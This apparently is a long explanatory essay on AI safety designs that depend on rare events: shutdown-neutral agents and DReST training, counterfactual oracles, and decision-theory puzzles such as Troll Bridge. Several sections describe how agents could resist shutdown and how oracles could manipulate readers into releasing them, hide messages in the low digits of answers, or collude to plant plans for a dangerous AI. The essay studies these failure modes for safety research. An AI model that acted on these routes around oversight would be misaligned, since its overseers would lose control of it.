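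An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares allowing shutdown with resisting it separately for each possible shutdown time. Allowing it yields 1 paperclip rather than 0 if shutdown comes after one step, and 3 rather than 2 if it comes after two, so the neutral agent always allows shutdown.

Resistance nearly always uses some time, energy or computing power that the agent could have spent on its goals, so the result should apply widely. Thornley discusses some exceptions. An agent might happen to build its paperclip factory on top of the only shutdown button, but operators can guard against this by having several buttons. It might also build other agents that resist on its behalf, but Thornley replies that the easiest agents for it to build are copies of itself, which would be neutral too.

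### Adding up the lengths

Neutrality often gives no verdict. Suppose a money-making agent can earn $1 now and nothing later, or nothing now and $3 in the second step. The first option is better if shutdown comes early and the second is better if it doesn't. To settle such cases, Thornley derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+, with the help of some further consistency assumptions. The agent chooses lottery X over a same-length lottery Y whenever

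sum of u(X given length l) > sum of u(Y given length l),

where both sums run over the lengths that have positive probability. This is an expected utility calculation without the probabilities of the lengths. Here the totals are 1 + 1 = 2 for the quick dollar and 0 + 3 = 3 for the investment, so the agent invests. It behaves like someone who is certain that nothing they do can change their chance of dying at any moment. Such a person would still save for next year but would see no point in paying for protection.

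A neutral agent might also be reckless. In Thornley's example, an agent can earn $1 by working or $2 by stealing, and it earns another $100 if it is still running in the second step. Its chance of being shut down before then is 1% if it works and 99% if it steals. Working yields $100 on average and stealing yields $3, but for any given shutdown time stealing earns $1 more, so a neutral agent steals.

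*Revisiting the shutdown problem* compares this reasoning to that of a tax dodger who argues that, whether or not he goes to jail, he will be better off for not having paid. Thornley discusses a similar case in which a driver refuses to pay a shady character to protect his car. The driver is making a mistake, because paying makes a smashed windscreen less likely and he would rather pay than have one. The neutral agent has no corresponding preference for running longer, so its reasoning is consistent, but the user is still about $97 worse off on average. Thornley's more practical answer is that the agent will let its operators shut it down, and they can then retrain it to dislike stealing.

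### When a shutdown time gets probability zero

Neutrality applies only to same-length lotteries. If resisting shutdown could lead to a different set of lengths than allowing it, the agent would have no preference between the two actions and might choose at random to resist.

Thornley argues that a competent agent never faces such a choice. Suppose an agent gave some length a positive probability if it took action a but zero if it took action b. If it took b, its probability for that length would stay at zero, so it might accept a bet that would lose it everything if shutdown came then and gain it nothing otherwise. Thornley concludes that a competent agent gives every length a positive probability whatever it does, which is regularity applied to shutdown times.

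An agent that rounds tiny probabilities to zero breaks this rule. Suppose a more capable version of the paperclip agent can reduce its chance of early shutdown to 10^-50 by resisting, with the same payoffs as before. If the agent keeps the exact figure, both actions could lead to either the shorter or the longer run, and Neutrality requires it to allow shutdown. If it stores 10^-50 as 0, resisting can lead only to the longer run, while allowing shutdown could still lead to either. The lotteries then overlap only in part, so the agent has no preference and picks at random. If it picks each action with equal probability, independently each time, it has a one in 1,024 chance of allowing shutdown ten times in a row.

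Saturation has the same effect. Either error becomes more likely as the agent gets better at resisting shutdown, because the chance that its resistance fails approaches zero, so the safeguard is least reliable in the most capable resisters, where it matters most. A probability floor, which can ruin Armstrong's compensation, does no harm at this step, because it keeps every length possible and Neutrality does not depend on how probable each length is. An estimate that swings between 10^-12 and 10^-30 is harmless for the same reason.

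Rounding can also disrupt choices that have nothing to do with resisting shutdown. Suppose an agent rounds any probability below 10^-50 to zero and must choose between a task with a 1% risk of shutdown at each step and one with a 2% risk. The longest run it considers possible is about 11,000 steps for the first task and about 5,500 for the second. Because the possible run lengths no longer match, the agent picks a task at random, even if one is a hundred times more valuable. Designers could avoid this by treating all runs longer than 1,000 steps as the same length. The agent might then use resources to postpone shutdown from step 2,000 to step 3,000, but that would be a smaller problem.

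### Full weight for unlikely lengths

Neutrality+ is sensitive to rounding in another way, even when the lotteries match. In an invented example that is not Thornley's, three lengths are possible. Option X has utilities of 1, 1 and 0 for the first, second and third lengths, and option Y has utilities of 0, 0 and 3. Under both options, the third length has a probability of 10^-50 and the other two are equally likely.

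| Calculation | X | Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | about 1 | 3 × 10^-50 | X |
| Neutrality+, exact probabilities | 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 | 0 + 0 + 3 = 3 | Y |
| Neutrality+, third length rounded to zero | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 + 0 = 0 | X |

With exact probabilities, the agent gives up a guaranteed gain to do better at a length that will almost certainly never occur. Rounding the probability to zero leads to the more sensible choice, but only by accident. An agent whose estimate is sometimes 10^-50 and sometimes 0 will switch between the two options for no good reason, and setting a minimum above zero for the estimate will make it choose Y every time.

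Thornley answers that utilities given different lengths have no common scale until the designers fix one, which they can do by training the agent to be indifferent between particular lotteries. Suppose a coin toss determines when the agent is shut down, with heads meaning early and tails meaning late. One lottery pays $1 before shutdown only on heads, and another pays $1 before shutdown only on tails. If the agent is indifferent between the two, a dollar counts equally at both lengths. The designers can also make a dollar at one length count the same as 50 cents at another, and the agent will then act as if the first length were half as likely. Thornley uses the same method to deal with infinitely many possible lengths, where an unweighted sum might have no finite value.

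This solves the problem with X and Y. If the third length counts for a thousandth as much as the others, Y's total falls to 0.003 and the agent chooses X with or without rounding. Training could plausibly produce a ratio of a thousand to one, and it doesn't have to get a weight of 10^-50 right.

But the weights stay fixed when the agent's circumstances change. If the operators announce that they will replace the agent tonight, it will still give next year the weight it learned in training. Changing the weights also doesn't help with lotteries that don't match, because POSL rules out a preference between them on any scale.

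A more serious problem is that the weight on each length stays the same whatever the agent does. Early shutdown may be common and deserve a large weight, yet have a probability of only 10^-50 if the agent resists. To apply Neutrality+, the agent must still predict how many paperclips it would make if it resisted and its operators shut it down early anyway. A learned model was probably never trained on anything like this. Suppose it predicts 5 when the correct number is 0. With equal weights, resisting then scores 5 + 2 = 7 and allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3 = 4, so the agent resists. An ordinary expected utility calculation would have multiplied the wrong prediction by 10^-50, so the error would have made no difference.

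Thornley considers a related case in which the agent makes no mistake. If it resists and keeps running, this may be evidence that it is powerful and can expect to make 10 paperclips rather than 2. Neutrality then doesn't settle the choice, and with equal weights Neutrality+ favours resisting by 10 to 4. Thornley replies that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power. The agent would therefore barely resist, which in his example raises its chance of a longer run only from 10% to 10.01%. This is a good reply when the agent reasons correctly about its own power, but a wrong guess about an unfamiliar situation could just as easily favour a serious attempt.

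The agent can also deliberately exploit unlikely lengths. Like the button agent of Soares and colleagues, it can manage the news by arranging to shut down unless its lottery ticket wins, because Neutrality+ gives running for a long time its usual weight even though it will probably never happen. Thornley accepts that neutral agents may make such commitments and considers them fairly benign, since the agent nearly always ends up switched off. He also expects the agent to be put off by what it must give up to make them, but a small sacrifice would not outweigh a jackpot.

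### Does the regularity argument cover learned agents?

Thornley's case against probabilities of zero concerns an agent that keeps one set of probabilities and updates them by conditioning on its evidence. He gives reasons to expect this of competent agents, such as that any other way of updating exposes them to sets of bets that guarantee a loss. But a language model works out its answer to each prompt afresh. It may treat early shutdown as impossible while it makes a plan, then readily accept an operator's message that shutdown is a minute away. Such a model would not have the inability to respond to evidence that was supposed to make zeros incompatible with competence.

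Training is also unlikely to remove the error. An event with a probability of 10^-50 will not occur in any training run, so an agent that rounds it to zero earns the same reward as one that doesn't. Nobody is likely to offer the agent the bet about the farm either. The argument gives a good reason to think an ideal agent would avoid probabilities of zero, though Easwaran, whom Thornley cites, rejects this kind of argument. But the argument does not identify anything in training that would make a real agent avoid them.

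Engineers programming the agent by hand could avoid both rounding problems by giving it a fixed list of lengths and having it predict the result of every action given each length, whether or not that length was possible. Armstrong's agent can handle the lost signal similarly, by setting it directly in its model. The agent could still make bad predictions about unfamiliar cases. But the POST-Agents Proposal relies on training, and a trained network need not contain such a list. It may have learned only a rough habit of choosing at random when the lengths look certain and not interfering with shutdown when they look uncertain. It might then switch between these behaviours when it is 99% sure of the length, long before the remaining probability falls to anything like 10^-50.

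### Training agents to choose at random

The training method is called DReST, short for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, tried it on simple agents that collect coins in a gridworld, a small maze of squares. The agent has a limited number of moves, but it can step on a button that delays shutdown. It plays the same maze many times without remembering its earlier runs. In run number i, a coin of value c earns a reward of

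λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, a is the number of times the agent has already chosen the current length, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the largest total value of coins it could collect in a run of that length. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the long one in both of its first two runs. In the third run, the formula multiplies its reward by 0.9 if it chooses the long one again and by about 1.11 if it chooses the short one. Alternating would earn the most reward, but the agent can't remember what it chose last time, so its best option is to choose each length with equal probability. Dividing by m keeps a longer run from earning more reward just because it offers more coins. Thornley and colleagues proved that any policy that earns the highest expected reward chooses each length with equal probability and collects as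 many coins as possible in runs of each length.

Their agents learned in only a single maze. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on 976 mazes and tested them on 200 that were not variants of the training mazes. They scored neutrality from 0, for always choosing the same length, to 1, for an even split between two lengths. DReST agents trained with the standard algorithms PPO and A2C scored 0.75 and 0.77, while agents trained with an ordinary reward scored 0. The DReST agents also collected a larger share of the coins available for their chosen length, 74% against 67% and 64% for the ordinary agents. The ordinary agents had done better on the training mazes, and Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random kept the DReST agents from overfitting.

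*Revisiting the shutdown problem* points out that the coin measure hides a drawback of neutral agents. An agent that always presses the button can often collect more coins in total, but a neutral agent will press it only half the time, however many coins a longer run would offer. Cullen and colleagues chose the measure deliberately, because rewarding total coins would teach agents to prefer longer runs.

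For language models, the researchers replaced the mazes with written choices. A typical training prompt in the fuller write-up of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* asks for a policy memo. The model can keep the default run of 40,000 timesteps and score up to 7, or ask for 60,000 and score up to 10. After training on 2,048 such prompts, Qwen3-8B's average probability of choosing the longer run fell from 99.5% to 49%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's fell from 79% to 50%. Among options of the same length, both models almost always avoided the worse one.

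These prompts state the lengths as certain. The more important test was whether training on them would lead to Neutrality when the lengths were uncertain. In one test prompt, the model is drafting a mayor's speech. It has a 60% chance of being shut down early, with a score of 4, and a 40% chance of being shut down later, with a score of 9. It can spend time reducing the chance of early shutdown to 30%, but this lowers both scores by one point. Interfering raises the expected score from 6 to 6.5, but Neutrality requires the model not to interfere.

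| Model | Average probability of interfering, before and after training | Share of prompts where interfering was the likeliest answer, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62%, 30% | 59%, 0.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 42%, 23% | 53%, 0% |

More randomness alone can't explain these results, because it would have moved both averages towards 50%. The trained Qwen model would still interfere about 30% of the time if the operators sampled its answers. They could reduce this to 0.6% by always taking its most likely answer, but that would replace its random choices with fixed ones that depended on which way it happened to lean. Neutrality allows interference that would raise a model's score given each length, but the trained Llama model also tended not to interfere in those cases. In an earlier experiment, a smaller Llama model could gain time by influencing a human overseer, and training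 reduced how often it did so from 91% to 47%.

Odds of 60/40 and 30/70 are far from the near-certain odds that could cause trouble. The trained models choose at random when a prompt states the lengths as certain, and mostly don't interfere with shutdown when it gives mixed odds. Researchers could test the cases in between by gradually lowering the chance of early shutdown that remains after interfering, to one in a million for example, and watching whether the rate of interference rises towards 50%. If it does, these models treat near-certainty as certainty, and they may start resisting shutdown at random well before the probability is small enough for a computer to round to zero.

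## The counterfactual oracle, graded only in a rare event

In AI safety, an oracle is a system that can only answer questions. It can still do harm, because people act on its answers. If a trusted oracle forecasts a rise in share prices, people will buy and prices will rise. An oracle rewarded for accuracy therefore has a reason to prefer forecasts that come true because people believe them. A very capable one might also find an answer that persuades its readers to let it out. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) assumes the worst, that at least one possible answer would persuade them. Its remedy, like Armstrong's lost shutdown signal, makes the AI's reward depend entirely on a rare event.

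In a design called a counterfactual oracle, the system hides the oracle's answer from everyone with a small probability e. This is called an erasure. When it happens, an automatic grader waits for the true figure to come out, compares it with the answer and rewards the oracle accordingly. If there is no erasure, the system shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero before anyone reads the answer. The oracle would therefore get no reward for persuading people to release it, because its episode would already be over.

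### Why accuracy still pays

Let F be the figure in question, o the oracle's answer, and m the value of F that the oracle expects on average if an erasure happens. Nobody reads an erased answer, so m does not depend on o. Suppose the grader's reward is minus the squared error, −(F − o)². The oracle's expected reward is then

e × E[−(F − o)² | erasure] = −e × [V + (m − o)²],

where V is the variance of F given erasure, which the answer cannot change. The best answer is o = m.

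This works for any proper scoring rule, meaning one that gives the highest expected score to an honest report of the average. Armstrong and O'Rourke use the family S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o)g′(o), where g is a smooth curve that bends upwards everywhere. The expected score given erasure is g(o) + (m − o)g′(o), which is the height at m of the tangent to the curve at o. The tangent lies below the curve except where they touch, so the expected score is highest when o = m.

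The probability e multiplies every answer's expected reward, so it cancels out when the oracle compares answers, just as the probability of tails did in the earlier coin example. An ideal oracle therefore doesn't need to know the size of e, as long as e is above zero. If it rounds e to zero, or treats its chance of being read as exactly 1, every answer has the same expected reward, including the one that would get it released.

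The oracle must also be unable to influence e. The squared-error reward is never above zero, so an oracle that could prevent erasures would gain by doing so. If the designers added a large constant to the reward, the oracle would instead gain by causing erasures.

Grading the oracle only after an erasure limits which questions people can ask. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is useful only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure, when nobody has seen the forecast. One erasure can cover many questions, though, and the oracle's reward is then the sum of its scores.

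### Twenty-six companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network, with one hidden layer of 128 neurons, to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If an erasure happens, the companies earn 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If people see the forecast, each company instead earns 70% of that amount plus 60% of its forecast. For example, a company that would have earned 6 and receives a forecast of 6 earns 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8.

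The network learned only from erasures. Its average squared error fell to zero in those cases, but not in the cases where people read the forecast. The design should produce this result, because the network was forecasting profits in a world without its forecasts. Under the experiment's rule, whenever people read a perfectly trained network's forecast, the company's profit is 30% higher than forecast, which gives an average squared error of about 19 across the 26 companies. An oracle graded on what happens after people read its forecast would do better by giving a self-confirming forecast, which for the company above is 10.5, because 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

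The experiment shows that a network can learn the counterfactual answer, and that this answer can differ a good deal from what actually happens. It doesn't test whether the design prevents manipulation, since the network couldn't plan an escape. It also provides little evidence about rare erasures, because the error plot counts erased episodes rather than all the questions asked.

### How rare can erasures be?

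The size of e matters a great deal for a system that has to learn. As an illustration that is not from the paper, if e is 10^-6, the chance that a million questions produce no graded answer is (1 − 10^-6)^1,000,000, or about 37%.

| Erasure probability | Graded answers expected from a million questions | Chance of none | Questions needed for 500 graded answers, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | practically 0 | 50,000 |
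| 10^-6 | 1 | 37% | 500 million |
| 10^-20 | 10^-14 | practically 100% | 5 × 10^22 |

If each answer had a 10^-20 chance of being graded, an oracle that answered a billion questions a second would receive its first grade after about 3,000 years, on average. Hudson (2025) makes the same point in *Joint Scoring Rules* about a related scheme, in which a decision maker sometimes acts at random so that every forecast has some chance of being tested. The amount of training data that scheme needs grows without limit as the probabilities shrink.

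Grading several questions per erasure is of limited help. If each episode has a thousand questions, one erasure yields a thousand grades, but they all come from the same moment in history, and the wait for the next erasure is just as long.

Training on old data would be quicker, but Wei Dai explains in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* that with a random draw, the oracle keeps learning while people use it, and any question may be graded. Paul Christiano had described the same arrangement in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. If the learner cannot predict the draw, it cannot tell the graded cases from the rest, so a system that behaves well when graded must behave well in general.

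That guarantee depends on how many answers have been graded. Suppose an oracle has learned to give manipulative answers to a certain kind of question. With e at 1%, people will read 99 such answers, on average, before the grader penalises one. With e at 10^-6, they will read about a million. An erasure rate of 1% loses one answer in a hundred, which seems a small loss for catching the habit that much sooner.

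A network that learns only from its erased answers never has to represent e, so rounding e to zero cannot harm it. But the exact value matters if training produces a network that plans ahead and considers its own chances of reward.

### Rewards outside an erasure

Suppose such an oracle thinks that a manipulative answer has a chance d of earning it a reward W without an erasure, perhaps because the shutdown might fail. Let G be the expected accuracy reward that it would give up in an erasure. The oracle then prefers to manipulate its readers if

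d × W > e × G.

If W and G are both 1 and e is 1%, the oracle answers honestly as long as d is below 1%. If e is 10^-6, a d of just over one in a million is enough to make it manipulate people. If e is 10^-20, almost any doubt about the shutdown mechanism is enough. With a probability floor of 10^-9 on d, this last oracle would always manipulate people, even if the true chance of a reward were zero. So the size of e is irrelevant only if the oracle is certain that it will get nothing outside an erasure. The design needs that certainty, which is a form of saturation.

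The incentive to manipulate is stronger if manipulation barely reduces accuracy. A message hidden after the third decimal place changes the answer by less than 0.001, which adds less than 10^-6 to the squared error. If e is 10^-6, the oracle would send the message for any d above 10^-12.

A commenter on *Oracle paper*, Armstrong's post announcing the work, described one way d could rise. An oracle might reason that if it gives a manipulative answer, other oracles like it have probably done the same. One of them may already have escaped and may free it just before it is shut down. The oracle's answer is evidence for these events, though it doesn't cause them.

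Another commenter asked why an oracle wouldn't keep giving manipulative answers until somebody read one. Armstrong replied that the reward covers a single episode, which ends before anyone reads the answer, and that the designers can define the reward and train the oracle that way. This reply is sound if the oracle pursues exactly the reward its designers specified, but Wei Dai points out that training may produce a system that pursues something else, such as success over many episodes.

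### Forecasting a world that has lost its forecasts

An oracle that behaves as intended still describes a world in which an erasure has happened, which may not be the world its users care about. The more useful the oracle became, the more an erasure would disrupt that world, and the less its forecasts would resemble what actually happened. In the discussion of Armstrong's *An oracle standard trick*, which recommends the method as a default for oracles, one reader imagined the stock market reacting when an erasure suddenly deprived businesses of forecasts they had come to rely on. An army that relied on the oracle might be in chaos, and its enemies might take advantage.

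Armstrong had told another reader that the oracle holds no false beliefs and only acts as if nobody will read its answer. That addresses the worry that a false belief might spoil its reasoning elsewhere, but not this objection, which applies even if all the oracle's beliefs are true. The size of the problem depends on how much the users would miss one answer. It is small for one forecast among many and large if one erasure removes everything a government was waiting for.

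If erasures are very rare, the designers also have to define an erasure by the result of the random draw. Otherwise the oracle, like the agent with the lost shutdown signal, will plan for erasures caused by a power cut or a saboteur.

*Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Armstrong, 2019) describes a more direct method that doesn't need a reward. The oracle predicts the next item in a series of observations, and a special signal in the series marks an erasure. The designers get a counterfactual forecast by having the oracle predict the next item as if the signal had just appeared. They can also compare its forecasts with and without the signal to see how much a forecast could influence events. For the company that would have earned 6, the forecast would be 6 with the signal and 10.5 without it. The oracle doesn't have to divide by e, but one that learns from data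 still needs enough examples of the signal to predict what follows it.

### Asking again

After an answer is erased, people will want to ask the question again, but Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid this. If a second oracle answers the same question, people will almost certainly read that answer. The first oracle can predict this, so it forecasts a world that the second oracle has influenced.

Under the rule for the 26 companies, one company would earn 6 with no forecast. If we ignore the small chance of two erasures in a row, a second oracle that expects no further questions answers 6 for this company. The first oracle expects people to read that 6, so it answers 7.8. If people were willing to ask a third time, the first oracle would answer 8.88, and with more repetitions its answer would approach 10.5, the self-confirming forecast that the design was meant to avoid.

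One reader of *Oracle paper* suggested that the oracle should also assume that all its future answers will be erased, which would make the ban unnecessary. Armstrong objected that n erasures in a row have probability e^n and would probably leave the user very frustrated, and that every answer would then depend on this strange world. Even with e at 1%, ten erasures in a row have a probability of 10^-20. Armstrong thought it better to reduce e than to allow repeated questions. Reducing e makes lost answers rarer, but it also makes grades rarer, so e can't be reduced very far for a learned oracle.

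In 2019 Armstrong offered $1,000 for good questions to put to an oracle. The rules of the *Contest* allowed one run per episode and generally barred other oracles from working on the same problem. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes doubt that operators would follow such a ban, since they would probably want all their answers and might rephrase a question whose answer they didn't get to see. Answers to related questions can also reveal what the oracle would have said. The grader would then score the oracle on a world its forecasts had influenced, and training would again reward self-confirming forecasts.

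### Other oracles

A ban on asking again is even harder to enforce between companies. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each have a counterfactual oracle and ask it about semiconductor prices. Each oracle assumes that nobody will see its own forecast but knows that people will see the other's. If each takes the other's forecast into account, the only stable pair of answers is self-confirming.

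A commenter on Wei Dai's post noted that the companies could avoid this by sharing one random draw. If e is 10^-6, both answers would disappear together once in 10^12 pairs of questions with separate draws, but once in 10^6 with a shared draw. But competing companies may not want to coordinate so closely.

Oracles might also cooperate on purpose. In *Hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles*, Armstrong concedes that two of them are enough to defeat the design. Each oracle's answer would contain hidden plans for a dangerous AI that would give the other oracle the maximum reward. The oracles never communicate, and each hides the plans because it expects the other to reason the same way. Armstrong had earlier proposed a way to block such deals, but it fails here because the new AI could probably see what each oracle had done. Whether oracles would attempt this depends on how they make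 decisions and the precautions around them. A reader pointed out that building only one oracle doesn't fully solve the problem, because it may suspect that others exist.

Changing e does not prevent this deal. The oracle receives the bribe only after its own answer has been erased and somebody has built the AI described in the other oracle's answer. The bribe and the reward for accuracy are therefore both multiplied by e, so e cancels. If the oracle has a chance q of receiving a bribe worth W once its answer has been erased, it accepts when q × W exceeds the reward for accuracy it gives up. Putting a message in the last few digits of its answer reduces accuracy very little.

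Hudson removes the incentive to manipulate without using a rare event. Two or more systems forecast what would follow from each action a decision maker might take, and each receives its own accuracy score minus the average score of the others. In Hudson's example, a type of patient has a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. A single forecaster does best by making extra care look useless, because the outcome is easier to predict when the chance of death is 90% than when it is 20%. With competing forecasters, an easier prediction raises everyone's score equally, so none gains. Assuming every forecaster knows the true probabilities, Hudson proves that honest forecasts are then an equilibrium and that the decision maker takes the best action. Because the scores always sum to zero, two forecasters cannot both gain from a deal unless they find a reward outside the scoring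 system.

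## Judging actions that the agent is almost certain not to take

In the designs described so far, the rare event is something that happens to the agent, such as a signal failing or nobody getting to read an answer, but an agent's own actions can also be rare events. Before rejecting an action, the agent has to work out what would happen if it took that action, and an agent that predicts itself well already gives the action a probability close to zero.

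### Evidential decision theory

Under evidential decision theory, an agent values an action by what it would expect on learning that it had taken it. The value of action a is

V(a) = sum of P(o given a) × u(o) over the possible outcomes o,

and the agent picks the action with the highest value. If it is certain that it will not take a, the conditional probabilities have a zero denominator.

Jessica Taylor discusses a simple case in *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* (2018). An agent that knows its own source code can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it predicts with certainty that it will take the $5. The value of taking the $10 is then undefined. If the program happens to substitute a low number, the agent takes the $5, which confirms the prediction. But if the agent gives any positive probability to taking the $10, even 10^-100, it correctly calculates that doing so would get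 it $10, so the problem arises only when that probability is rounded to zero.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, point out that the problem is general, because a sufficiently accurate description of a deterministic world gives probability 0 to every action the agent will not take. Designers could keep the agent a little uncertain about its own choices, but Soares and Fallenstein find this unsatisfactory because the agent can still badly misjudge the value of an action that has positive probability.

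### The cosmic ray

One example is an agent that almost always takes the worse of two actions and takes the better one only if cosmic rays hit it. The agent therefore treats taking the better action as a sign that it has been damaged.

Here is the case with invented numbers. Action A pays 1 and action B pays 100. The agent chooses B on purpose with probability 10^-12. With probability 10^-9 a ray damages it and makes it do B, and the damage costs 1,000. The probability of damage given B is

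10^-9 / (10^-9 + 10^-12) ≈ 99.9%,

so the value of B is 100 − 0.999 × 1,000 = −899, and the agent chooses A. Yet choosing B on purpose would not attract any rays. It would have earned the agent 99 more.

The agent's arithmetic is correct, and its probabilities may all be correct too. B looks terrible because the agent almost never chooses it on purpose, and this in turn keeps the agent from choosing it. If the agent had started out expecting to choose B, the ray would have barely affected the calculation, B would have looked worth about 100, and the agent would have chosen it.

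| Probability of choosing B on purpose | Probability of damage given B | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, after rounding | 100% | −900 | A |
| 10^-12 | 99.9% | −899 | A |
| 10^-9 | 50% | −400 | A |
| 10^-6, after applying a floor | 0.1% | 99 | B |

A probability floor of 10^-6 on deliberate B therefore makes the agent switch to B, which is the better action. The floor only has to make a deliberate B about nine times as likely as a ray. But a model that applies the same floor to every event will also raise the probability of a ray to 10^-6. The chance of damage given B is then 50%, and the agent goes back to A. If the estimate of either probability is unstable, the agent could switch back and forth between A and B.

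Taylor's repair for the $5 and $10 problem doesn't help with the ray. It takes the limit of the estimates made by a series of agents that take each action with smaller and smaller positive probability. For the $10 bill, every agent in the series gets the right answer, so the limit is right too. In the ray case, as the probability of a deliberate B shrinks towards zero, the share of B actions caused by damage approaches 100%.

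### Acting at random

The floor works by overstating how often the agent chooses B. Designers could instead make the higher figure true by having the agent explore, which means choosing its action at random with probability e. If e is 2 × 10^-6 and there are two actions, a healthy agent tries B about once in a million decisions. B is then worth about 99, and the agent starts choosing it.

The obvious drawback of random exploration is that some actions are not safe to try even once. *Musings on Exploration*, by the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor, mentions launching a nuclear arsenal, flying downward near the ground and overwriting one's own source code with random bits. Suppose the agent explores with probability e = 10^-6, choosing at random from a thousand actions. It will explore each action about once every billion decisions, which is less than 12 days at a thousand decisions a second.

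An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from random actions when someone is predicting its behavior. Suppose a partner cooperates whenever it expects the agent to cooperate, and the agent occasionally defects at random. The partner can't predict these defections, so it cooperates anyway, and the agent learns that defecting gets it a better outcome. The agent then starts defecting on purpose, the partner comes to expect this and stops cooperating, and both end up worse off.

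Diffractor would rather have the agent experiment only when it expects the information to be worth the risk, and ask a human when it suspects a trap. *An environment for studying counterfactuals* dismisses exploration altogether as "a hack", arguing that a good decision theory should work with whatever uncertainty the agent naturally has. In the ray case, however, the agent's natural uncertainty about whether it will deliberately take B is only 10^-12, which is far too little for this.

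### The chicken rule

Some theoretical agents choose by searching for proofs of statements such as "if I take the $10, I get $10". These agents face a version of the zero-denominator problem, because in logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false. An agent that can prove it won't take the $10 can therefore prove both "if I take the $10, I get nothing" and "if I take the $10, I get a million dollars". Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a program that always outputs Low, where High pays 3, Medium pays 2 and Low pays 1. Since the program provably never outputs Medium, a proof search may find a proof that Medium would pay 3 and so select it as the best option.

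The chicken rule prevents this by having the agent immediately take any action that it can prove it will not take. A proof that the agent will leave the $10 would cause it to take the $10, so if its logic is consistent, no such proof exists and the agent never has to act on the rule. For agents that use probabilities, the corresponding rule is to take any action to which they assign probability 0.

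This rule doesn't help with the ray, which keeps the probability of B above zero. Rounding also makes the rule dangerous. An agent might correctly put its chance of launching the arsenal at 10^-400, but if its number format rounds that to 0, the rule requires it to launch. A variant that applies to any action with a probability below some threshold can require the launch even without the rounding error. This variant works much like random exploration, except that the agent's own probabilities replace the random draw.

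### Troll Bridge

Under both repairs, the agent occasionally takes an action for some reason other than that it looks best. *Troll Bridge*, a 2019 post by Abram Demski based on results by Sam Eisenstat, describes a world where doing this can hurt the agent. The agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge and 0 for staying put. If it crosses for a "dumb reason", such as the chicken rule or a random draw, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent loses 10. It seems the agent should cross because crossing is a good idea.

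A short argument shows that the agent won't cross. It uses Löb's theorem, which concerns formal systems such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. If such a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can prove S itself. Let S be the statement that if the agent crosses, the bridge blows up. Suppose S is provable and the agent crosses. The agent respects proofs, so it expected −10 from crossing and 0 from staying. Since crossing looked worse, the agent must have crossed because of the chicken rule or a random draw, and in either case the troll blows up the bridge. So if S is provable, S is true. By Löb's theorem, S is provable. The agent therefore expects an explosion and stays where it is.

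The argument doesn't depend on the size of the risk. If the agent thought there was one chance in a million that it would cross for a dumb reason, an ordinary expected-value calculation would value crossing at about 9.99998 units. The agent still refuses to cross, and would refuse even if an explosion meant losing only 0.000001 units. A learning agent may cross safely many times, collecting 10 units each time, and still stop once it finds the proof.

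Diffractor considers the problem unfair because one can design a troll to target almost any method of exploration. Even a person might never learn to cross if the bridge exploded whenever they thought of trying something unusual. Demski answers that an ordinary learning system, which does no logical reasoning, can still learn to cross if it starts out optimistic enough, while the logical agent can't, whatever its initial beliefs. One reader finds the agent's reasoning perfectly sane. Demski replies that a chess player can't know a move is insane before working out its consequences, and so shouldn't assume it is insane while working them out.

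Demski does not expect trolls to be common, but the milder version, in which the agent is punished only for exploring, could easily occur by accident. For example, if operators reset a machine whenever it does something odd, every experiment it tries will seem to turn out badly.

### What logical inductors guarantee

An agent with limited computing power can't deduce everything that follows from its own source code, so it needs probabilities for statements that it could in principle prove. A logical inductor is a theoretical algorithm that supplies them. It treats probabilities as prices in a market where simple programs trade shares that pay 1 if a statement turns out to be true. It sets the prices so that no reasonably fast trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. As a result, its prices come to reflect patterns that it can't yet prove. For instance, it learns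 to give a 10% chance that a very distant digit of pi is a 7. These guarantees hold in the long run, with no limit on how long that might be.

The guarantees are much weaker for actions that the agent rarely takes. Traders can bet on what the agent will earn if it takes the $10, but they get their money back if it takes the $5. A rich trader can therefore keep the agent from ever taking the $10 by betting that it is worthless, without losing any money.

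According to *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well*, the estimate for an action can be badly wrong only if the action's probability is low, so the error multiplied by the probability stays small. If that product is at most 10^-6, the estimate for an action with a probability of one half can be off by at most two millionths, while the estimate for an action with a probability of 10^-9 can be off by as much as 1,000.

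Exploration makes the lying trader lose money, because the agent sometimes takes the $10 and the trader's bet is settled. *density zero exploration*, which presents an idea of Scott Garrabrant's, shows how little exploration is enough. If the agent explores with probability 2^-n at decision n, it is expected to explore only about once in its whole existence, and a rich trader can survive that loss. If it explores with probability 1/n, the expected number of explorations grows without limit, though it reaches only about 14 after a million decisions. The trader eventually runs out of money, yet exploration becomes so rare that it barely lowers the agent's average reward.

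A cleverer trader could lie only at decisions 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, where exploring with probability 1/n again gives about one exploration in total. Garrabrant's full scheme therefore adds some exploration along every sequence of decisions that a fast program could pick out. This approach assumes that mistakes have only short-term effects. If one action would destroy everything of value, the agent must never take it, but the scheme requires the agent to keep exploring.

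### Setting the action by hand

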